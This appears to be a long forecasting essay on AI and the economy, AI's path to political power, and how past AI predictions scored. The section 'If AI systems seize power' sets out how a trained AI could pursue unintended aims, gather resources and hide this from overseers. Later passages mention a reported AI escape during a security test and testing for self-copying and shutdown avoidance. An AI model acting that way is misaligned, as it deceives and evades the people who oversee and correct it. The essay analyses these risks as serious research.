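The strongest reply is that the five conditions aren't independent. If AI can do research as well as people, it can work on cheaper robots, better power plants and safer software, and so remove many of the obstacles. One breakthrough could satisfy most of the conditions at once. Multiplying five separate probabilities would then give far too low an estimate.

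Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) describe the mechanism in more detail. New ideas raise output, but a richer country doesn't automatically get more people to think of them. It can, however, buy more AI workers. Extra output pays for computers to run more AI workers, who produce more goods and ideas, and that output pays for still more computers. This workforce could also grow much faster than any human population. Rapid automation would raise output further while it lasted.

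In response to the bottleneck argument, *Explosive growth from AI automation* accepts that physical limits exist but objects that critics rarely quantify how much acceleration those limits would still allow. The objection seems fair, since even the fixed-proportions example allows ten years of growth at 17.5%.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* presents an economic model in which growth exceeds 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50 to 70%. These results depend on how flexible the economy is and how quickly automation spreads. If tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, making 30% of them free would raise output by 43% in total, about two years' growth at 20%.

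In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu also appeals to history. Growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. But those countries could copy existing machines and methods, whereas the US would have to invent most of what it needed. The two earlier accelerations also took far longer than a decade.

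The reply is weakest on timing. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50%, assuming AI that can broadly replace human labour. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so the two positions are compatible. Double-digit growth by 2036 would require AI to automate research soon, and the results to then spread through construction, transport, care and other physical work within a few years. The feedback loop makes this more likely than a list of separate obstacles suggests, but the robots and the factories that make them would still take time to build. Moll and Imas therefore have the better case about the next 10 to 15 years.

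### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's economic model is useful because it shows what someone must believe to expect each outcome. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, which start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 but differ in their assumptions about 2030.

| | Starting point | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | | |
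| Tasks within AI's reach | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI-assisted work that AI does alone | Same as in each scenario | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | Same as in each scenario | 50 | 25 | 0 |
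| *Results in 2030* | | | | |
| Yearly growth | 2.0% without AI | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario requires the share of work done with AI to rise more than twentyfold in three and a half years, doubling about every nine or ten months. Capability, meaning the range of work AI can do, has to grow by a factor of 3.6, and adoption, meaning people's use of AI within that range, has to grow even more, by a factor of 6.

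A short formula gives most of the productivity result:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks within reach × share of that work done with AI × gain per task

The formula uses the logarithm of the gain per task, which is 0.8 in the extreme scenario. Multiplying the terms gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14.4%, close to the full model's 13.4%. Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the result.

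Small differences in such inputs explain much of the dispute among economists. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 papers that use the same formula with different inputs. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points.

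In the extreme scenario, output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, far more than the 13.4% productivity gain. Much of the difference comes from investment, which leaves the economy with 56% more capital. If capital is harder to add than the model assumes, the gain in output could fall to 21%.

Almost none of the growth comes from faster research. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model simply assumes that AI has become much more productive and doesn't calculate what self-improving AI would achieve. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics and the feedback from research to further automation, so the extreme scenario isn't an upper limit. Some outside economists who reviewed a draft thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while more than one thought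 the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

The model stops in 2030, so it can't show whether growth of 15% would last. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while people were adopting it. Once everyone had electric light, output per hour stayed higher, but the boost to growth ended. AI could raise growth for longer if it continues to speed up invention.

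Clark's figure of $44 trillion for output in the extreme scenario is adjusted for inflation, since Anthropic uses 2025 prices. If inflation ran at 2% a year, the figure would be more than $48 trillion in 2030 prices, so anyone who takes $44 trillion as a nominal figure will underestimate the growth it implies. If the economy grew by 2.5% a year, as the economists in the Chicago Fed study expect, it would reach the same real size in about 2040.

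The paper measures growth in logarithms, so its 15.4% growth rate is equivalent to 16.6% in ordinary terms. Moll and Imas use the same rate for an economy in which people become ten times as rich in 15 years. That rate would also be enough for MacAskill's side to win the bet.

Even in the extreme scenario, AI would not run the economy. It would do about 27% of all tasks by itself, so a question that defined delegation as more than half of today's paid work would resolve "no". The economic harm to people could still be severe. Unemployment among office and professional workers would reach 17.9%, and nearly all the extra income would go to the owners of capital. By the paper's estimate, a transfer of about 9% of GDP could restore these workers' lost income and still leave everyone else better off, but governments would have to choose to make it.

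The scenarios also show how much a forecast can depend on the question. In August 2026 the researchers asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. The answers implied growth of 5.3% in 2030. Members of the public who were asked directly about growth in the Chicago Fed study expected 2.4%. The surveys took place at different times and the second figure is a five-year average, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. People may expect AI to change a great deal of work without calculating what that would do to GDP.

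### What economic data can show so far

The figures available by autumn 2026 showed no sign of explosive growth. According to the baselines in the Chicago Fed study, the economy had grown by 2.4% a year over the previous five full years, and output per hour by 1.9% a year. In September, Korinek and colleagues still described AI's effects on the labour market as relatively muted, although the use of AI had grown rapidly.

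Ordinary data in 2026 are weak evidence against the extreme scenario, because all three of Anthropic's scenarios predict such data. The scenarios coincide in mid-2026, and nearly all the difference between them appears after 2027. The data are stronger evidence against forecasts that an explosion would already have begun.

A strong growth figure would also be hard to interpret. When a company builds a data centre, GDP includes the spending immediately, even if the AI never does anything useful. But the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that firms often record the cost of training models as an ordinary expense, so it doesn't count as investment, and that GDP can miss the productivity gains AI brings to other firms. The official figures can therefore overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its wider effects. The IMF (2026) says the same problem hid the early gains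 from information technology.

Labour's share of income is closer to what the scenarios describe, but its level depends on the definition. Anthropic's model starts from 60%, while the Chicago Fed study gives 55.5% for 2025, so only changes within one series are worth comparing with the forecasts. A fall of four points in four years would match the substantial scenario and be almost as large as the decline over the four decades after 1980, but a fall of half a point could have many causes other than AI.

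The evidence on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a US study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. This fits the fear that AI will replace beginners first. But Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark that was largely unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may be responsible. Wages in the most exposed sectors hadn't fallen. McCrory's finding that unemployment hadn't risen faster in exposed jobs is further evidence against AI replacing workers, though a firm can stop hiring graduates for some time before anyone loses a job.

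Data on how much work people do with AI should distinguish the scenarios sooner than GDP data will. On the paper's adoption curves, AI would take part in about 7% of all tasks at the start of 2028 in the extreme scenario and about 2% in the modest one. A good survey could detect that difference if it covered tasks and not just whether a firm uses AI. It would measure how much work people have delegated to AI, but not who makes the decisions.

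## From AI capability to political power

AI could do most of a government's paperwork without holding any power over it, because power depends on who makes decisions and whether anyone can overrule them. AI could gain such power in three ways. Officials could delegate decisions to AI until nobody checks them. Institutions could come to depend on AI so heavily that people lose influence without choosing to give it up. AI systems could seize power against human will. People would have different opportunities to stop each of these, and a forecaster who gives a single probability for "AI takeover" may have only one of the three in mind.

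### When officials delegate decisions

Governments usually start delegating to an AI system by using it as an adviser. It sorts applications or drafts decisions, and an official approves each one. That approval can become a formality, as with the bank's loan officers. Lawmakers may then drop the approval requirement, giving the system legal authority over decisions it was already making in practice.

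People can interrupt this at any stage. A minister can order slower reviews, a court can cancel the decisions, and a parliament can require a signature again. But they first have to find out that something is wrong, which usually requires that someone harmed by the system can complain to a person with the power to act.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system meant to fight corruption in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Rama has since stressed in a speech that decision-making "will remain human", according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a page from the Albanian government. The speech cites full-year figures for 2025, so Diella had been a minister for months when Rama said in it that the government was ready to start building the new procurement system.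 The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister set a target of the following autumn for bringing AI into procurement.

The government says people decide who wins a contract, but how much they will decide in practice is less clear. Rama wants Diella to keep a virtual file on every business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, and to oversee the technical specifications, the spending limits and the evaluation of bids. An official who receives a ranked list of bids, based on specifications that Diella helped to write, may have little left to do except sign. The government could help show how much officials decide by publishing how often they depart from Diella's ranking.

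The people who build such a system also have power over it. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that, a year after the appointment, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. Someone who cannot bribe Diella could still bribe the people who choose its data and settings.

Governments have given much simpler software more authority in practice. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, a computer averaged each welfare recipient's yearly income by fortnight, compared the average with the income the person had reported, and treated the difference as a debt. Recipients had to prove that a debt was wrong. The method was unlawful, and the government dropped it after a legal challenge and later refunded the money. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare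 benefit claims for fraud checks, and the officials who reviewed the claims could not see why the model had flagged them. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the wider scandal, in which the authority had wrongly reclaimed benefits.

The courts, the press and parliament still worked in both countries, but it took them years. Evidently, a system can hold authority in practice for a long time while every legal means of removing it still exists.

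### How human influence could fade

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if AI progress is steady and no AI system ever tries to take power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot run without human work and thought.
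3. If institutions need people less, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying.
6. If these failures grow together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

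The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Companies therefore have to please people both as customers and as staff. Governments need people too. A state funded by taxes on workers has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials and judges, who can apply a harsh law leniently. AI could reduce all of these needs. Governments could raise revenue by taxing the profits of the companies that own AI, and they could use it to run surveillance and weapons without the moral objections that might lead a person to refuse.

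The best historical evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Their rulers need taxpayers less and can buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy, and political scientists have long linked this to weaker representation. The comparison supports the third premise, though not for every country. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Many countries that gain wealth from AI would also have well-established elections, which may slow the weakening of representation there. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, and AI might remove that limit too.

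In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer, with less crime and better public services, but have less and less say in how things run. In the extreme one, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them. The milder outcome would be hard to notice, since GDP and most other official figures would look excellent. The paper therefore suggests new measurements, such as the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, the complexity of legislation, and the role of AI in courts and security forces. Forecasters could turn some of these into questions with verifiable answers if someone collected the data.

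### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on who should be liable for what AI agents do, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how these rights could survive but stop mattering. In its scenario, institutions come to treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Each time they do, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge the next decision.

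Both papers could be right about which formal rights people will have, but they disagree about what an election could still change. Suppose voters choose a government that has promised to abolish a tax. Their vote has still changed policy if the AI-run tax office stops collecting the tax the following month, however little of the office's work people do, but not if the ministry learns that nobody can safely alter the system.

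A second objection is harder to answer. If AI systems follow their owners' instructions, the power that ordinary people lose should pass to the owners, or to whoever controls the state, and not to the machines. Shareholders today often know little about the companies they own and still receive the profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite a point by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs anyway. This is a good reason to doubt that today's rich will stay on top. But the entrepreneurs were human, so the example fits a transfer of power between people better than a loss of human control. (For everyone outside the new elite, the difference might be small.)

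People could also ask their AI systems for a warning, since an AI that reliably serves a voter's interests should be able to tell her that her influence is shrinking and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues don't think this is enough, because everyone can see a problem and still be unable to act on it without losing out to competitors. A bank that keeps its loan officers loses customers even if its AI has fully explained the long-term danger. An important open question is whether AI advice would also help people make and keep agreements with their competitors.

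Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out serious opposition. He argues that every feedback in them pushes society towards catastrophe, whereas people in real societies organise, strike, pass laws and change their minds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people can choose to go through. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives. His criticism gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win. Some of the mechanisms he lists, such as countries taking different paths and societies becoming locked into earlier choices, could make human influence harder to recover.

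Governments could limit AI's power by requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue to support people, or restricting what AI can own. Kulveit and colleagues regard these measures mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts such rules alone may fall behind others. Taxing AI companies to support citizens would also make people dependent on the state instead of employers, and the state would depend on them much less than they depend on it.

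*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a fairly strict standard for the point of no return. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. People who merely depend on AI don't meet that standard if they could still learn to take the work back, even if that took ten years.

The six premises also contain no dates, and the previous section's figures suggest that the process would be far from complete by 2036 unless growth is extraordinary. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers would still receive 45% of income in 2030, so governments would still depend heavily on taxing them. Kulveit and colleagues do quote one dated estimate, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch published in 2024. On top of other dangers, he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control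 of the Earth to AGI in a way that led to extinction, and placed 80% of that risk between 2030 and 2040:

0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

If he spread the 40% evenly over the decade, his probability of losing control by mid-2036, when Musk's ten years end, would be a little over a quarter. This is one researcher's estimate, but it is one of the few that give a probability for roughly the period Musk had in mind.

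### If AI systems seize power

The argument that AI could take power by force or deception starts with how AI is trained. Developers reward behaviour they like rather than writing a system's aims into it directly, so it may end up with an aim that nobody intended. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any aim, so a system that plans well over long periods would have reason to acquire them and to hide this from people who might object. If it were capable enough, or if many such systems worked in important places, people might discover the problem too late. Musk's argument about intelligence and rule includes only the last of these steps.

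Developers could interrupt this early by finding the unwanted aim in tests, limiting what the system can reach, or monitoring what it does. Governments could block its release. After release, switching off a system that has prepared for it is much harder than declining to release it would have been. Officials who delegate too much can learn from their mistakes over several years, but people might not have that long to stop a system with an unwanted aim.

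AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* questions whether AI would have the kind of aims that would lead it to seize power. In its example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two conflict when energy runs short because each project needs all of it. The argument that AI would seize power relies on AI pursuing its aims as single-mindedly as these two people. But a system can tend to produce an outcome in many circumstances without wanting everything that would help to produce it. An AI tax system, for example, might collect taxes reliably for years without trying to stop officials from replacing it. The risk therefore depends heavily on which kind of system training tends to produce, and that could change as developers train AI for longer and more independent work.

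Expert forecasts and a US government order give some evidence about whether governments would step in. In May and June 2026, experts in a LEAP survey forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both models were already on the market, so this didn't settle the question, but it showed that in mid-2026 a government could still order a leading AI company to cut off many of its customers.

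### An attempt to settle the disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, examines why well-informed people differ so much about the worst outcomes. The project followed on from the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the experts in the concerned group. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The researchers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so neither represents experts in general.

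At the start of the debate, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate itself. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

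The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort and misunderstanding don't explain the result. The two groups also agreed about capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

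The sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed about what would follow, including how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything that matters and how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction. The sceptics were more likely to think that killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and that society would respond adequately to the danger. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting.

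The researchers asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. At least half of each group had a question that was at least 5 to 10% as informative as hearing from an oracle whether the catastrophe would happen. To show how much that is, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a forecaster who starts at 25%. The crux event has a 20% chance of happening. If it does, her estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out to what she believes now:

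0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics generally wanted to see such abilities demonstrated before they would accept the theory. The escape during a security test that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is at least the type of evidence they had asked for. Questions about near-term economic effects, which dominate public debate about AI, were expected to do little to narrow the gap.

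The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics spreading the risk over many more centuries. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, to at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

### Why risk by 2100 is a different question from takeover by 2036

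The 20% and the 0.12% are forecasts of existential catastrophe, though people sometimes quote them as forecasts of AI takeover. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. If AI ran every government in 2036 while eight billion people lived comfortably, that would not count.

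The dates differ just as much, since the forecasts run to 2100 rather than 2036. If the yearly risk were constant, a 20% chance of extinction by 2100 would imply about 4% by the end of 2036, and the sceptics' 0.12% would imply about 0.02%. The concerned group almost certainly didn't think the risk was constant, so the conversion is only a rough guide to their expectations about extinction, and it doesn't cover political outcomes.

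Another of the project's questions is much closer to Musk's claim. The researchers asked when participants would agree that AI had displaced humans as the primary force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Even the concerned group's median is nine years later than Musk's deadline, although people with a median of 2045 may well see a substantial chance of it happening by 2036. The wording is also somewhat ambiguous. If people gladly followed the advice of AI systems that served them faithfully, participants might disagree about whether AI had become the primary force.

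This 405-year gap is the clearest sign of where the two groups mainly disagree. They gave almost the same probability to powerful AI by 2100, but one group expected AI to gain political power soon after it became capable, while the other expected that to take centuries.

Other surveys cover political effects over roughly the right period but concern the power of people rather than AI. LEAP asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently classes only China and Russia as authoritarian, and the median expert expects little change. If AI progress is rapid, though, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies on the list will have become authoritarian by then. In some of those countries, a small group of people would presumably gain more control by using AI to watch and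 repress everyone else.

The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts about the balance of power between states and companies in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 75% expect nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state, and almost 70% expect the leading AI laboratories to be the most powerful of these actors. Only 5% think regulators, courts and other domestic institutions will keep up with AI. People, not AI, run these laboratories, at least for now, but a government that can't control a company would find it difficult to control the company's AI.

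| Who answered | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, 2023 | AI-caused existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | AI-caused existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | AI displaces humans as the primary force | No deadline | Median date 2045 |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | AI displaces humans as the primary force | No deadline | Median date 2450 |
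| Critch, 2024 | Humanity cedes control in a way that leads to extinction | 2030 to 2040 | 40% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if slow |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | At least two more of the ten largest economies are authoritarian | By 2040 | About 25% if AI progress is rapid |
| Foreign policy experts | Nonstate actors gain leverage over the state | By 2035 | 75% of respondents expect it |

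The last answer is a share of people, not a probability. Few panels have asked about the event Musk predicted, or even about AI holding formal authority in a national government by 2036. A reader who wants a probability for either has to estimate it from forecasts of other things.

### Whether good forecasters of AI are good at politics

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the credibility some people have earned by predicting AI progress should not extend to their predictions about its political effects. The successful forecasters mostly extended straight lines on graphs of AI progress and took the results seriously even when they sounded like science fiction. That method can't predict how a political party will respond to AI, whether the US and China will negotiate, or whom voters will blame for lost jobs. Nardo expects how AI turns out to depend increasingly on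 questions like these.

The main evidence is "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It tells a single detailed story, year by year, up to 2026. Nardo credits it with five correct predictions. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents that work in groups. He expected revenue by 2023 to be high enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and the largest training run of 2024 to use around 5 × 10²⁵ operations. He called 2026 the age of the AI assistant, and he expected chatbots to talk about their feelings and companies to shape what they said.

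Nardo also lists four predictions that failed. Kokotajlo expected a large increase in AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological versions, censorship and personalised feeds that sorted people into bubbles, and AI that changed people's political views. He has since said that propaganda increased less than he had feared, and that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

The division between the five successes and the four failures is less clean than it looks. Among the successes, the forecast about revenue was economic, and the one about chatbots' feelings was partly about how companies would behave. The four failures all follow from the idea that AI would quickly become very good at controlling what people read and believe, so they may amount to one large mistake. Nardo also chose which claims to list, and Kokotajlo attached no scorable probabilities to the story.

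Despite these problems, the scenario supports a narrower conclusion. Kokotajlo did well where the outcome depended on what models could do and what a few companies would gain by selling them, but badly where millions of people had to change their habits or opinions. Each time he was wrong, he predicted too much political effect too soon. This is only one forecaster and one scenario, but a prediction of AI takeover by 2036 depends on the same kind of step from AI capability to political effect that he overestimated.

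Nardo's second example is weaker. *AI 2027* wrongly expected China to begin merging its AI efforts in 2026; DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. However, the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* listed China's centralisation as a conservative assumption, one that made its forecast of an American lead harder to reach, so the error does little to weaken that forecast.

Nardo also notes that *AI 2027* is less precise than the 2021 scenario, although a whole team spent months on it and looked only two years ahead instead of five. He attributes this to the growing importance of politics. A simpler explanation is that the team had become more careful about stating its uncertainty. A range of dates is usually a better forecast than one vivid story, even if the story turns out to be mostly right.

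Nardo's impression that the AI Futures Project leaves the political response out of its models is more important. The group's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applied only if people did not deliberately slow development. Whether people will do so is a political question. Superforecasters have a much better record on political questions, at least over short periods, but they have repeatedly underestimated AI's capabilities. Estimating the probability of a political takeover by 2036 requires both kinds of judgment, and neither group has yet shown that it is good at both.

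## How recent forecasts about AI have scored

Nobody can score a forecast for 2036 yet, but many predictions about AI have reached their deadlines since 2022. On one public scorecard, four of the five bold claims settled were wrong, mostly because AI had done less than people promised. A review of the past 18 months concluded that almost everyone had expected too little of AI. Both findings can be right, partly because the grading methods differ.

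### Three ways to grade a dated claim

Suppose a bank's chief executive predicts that AI will answer most customer calls within six months, and it takes 15 months. Someone who checks only the deadline marks the prediction wrong, while someone who measures the delay finds that the change took 15 / 6 = 2.5 times as long as predicted. The pace of progress was therefore 6 / 15 = 40% of what the executive predicted.

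Once the event has happened, delay and pace give the same information. But a grader can estimate the pace before then, by dividing the time the forecast allowed for the progress so far by the time elapsed. If AI answers as many calls at the end of June as the executive had expected by mid-March, the pace is a little over 40%.

A deadline test treats a claim that comes true a month late the same as one that never comes true. Delay can't be measured until the event happens, so an average delay leaves out the predictions that never came true and makes the people who made them look more accurate than they were. A ratio can also hide how much the lateness matters. Nine extra months at a call centre is a nuisance, but the same ratio would turn Musk's ten years into 25 and move his date to 2051.

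None of these methods uses a probability. If a forecaster gave the bank's plan a 30% chance and it runs late, that doesn't show her forecast was bad. Her Brier score over many forecasts would be a fairer test. Company leaders rarely state probabilities, so people who grade their claims have to use these cruder methods.

### Why most bold claims count as missed

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) applies the deadline test to what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By 4 September it had settled five of the 11 predictions, one as correct and four as wrong. The correct one was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The wrong ones were Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's claim that AI agents would join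 the workforce that year, Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code, and a 2016 claim about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning.

Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, looked at delay instead. He concluded in an October 2026 review that AI company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. A listener would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Nearly every claim in that range misses its deadline, so if Todd's rule is right, a scorecard like the Ledger's should consist mostly of misses.

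As The Information later recalled, Amodei said in March 2025 that within three to six months, 90% of all code would come from AI. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was probably false in the straightforward sense even at his own company, although Amodei seemed to call it "absolutely true". In January 2026, Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* reported that leading engineers at the two companies no longer wrote any of their code themselves. If they were typical of their colleagues, the change at these companies took about ten months instead of six, which is 1.7 times as long as predicted, or 60% of the predicted pace.

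However, Amodei's prediction was about all code, and two AI companies employ a tiny share of the world's programmers. A grader who applied the prediction as he stated it would need figures from employers such as banks, hospitals and carmakers, and would probably record a longer delay. Counting lines can also overstate AI's contribution, because a program can produce thousands of lines that save nobody any time. AI could therefore write 90% of the lines while doing much less than 90% of the work.

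The choice of measure may have decided the verdict on Hinton's forecast. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The Ledger marks this as missed because the number of US radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That increase is good evidence against his advice, but his forecast was about how well software would read scans, and a hospital can buy excellent software and still hire more radiologists.

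Some older predictions did badly by any scoring method. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be capable within 20 years of doing any work a man can do. After 61 years, more than three times as long as he predicted, they still cannot do all of it. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, after 39 years, or at about a quarter of the predicted pace.

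Both quotations appear on Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects AI predictions, from Simon's to Musk's, and marks most of them as wrong. Neither this site nor the Ledger can show how often AI predictions in general come true, because both select bold claims. A forecaster who never predicted anything surprising would stay off such lists and, as the annual State of AI Report points out, would score well without saying anything informative. The report's own 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025 scored 57%, with half credit for those that came partly true. That score is perhaps a better guide to how an informed forecaster who takes some risks will do, although the same people made and graded the predictions.

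### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a stricter test because its participants gave probabilities and knew their forecasts would be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, and the forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The tournament encouraged them to forecast accurately and to write explanations that would improve other people's forecasts.

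By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
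| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are poor forecasts. If each row were a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score would be 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. All four misses occurred because language models improved faster than the participants expected, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

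Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Climate technology may be part of the reason, because the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The hydrogen figures are a reason not to correct for the AI misses by expecting every technology to arrive sooner.

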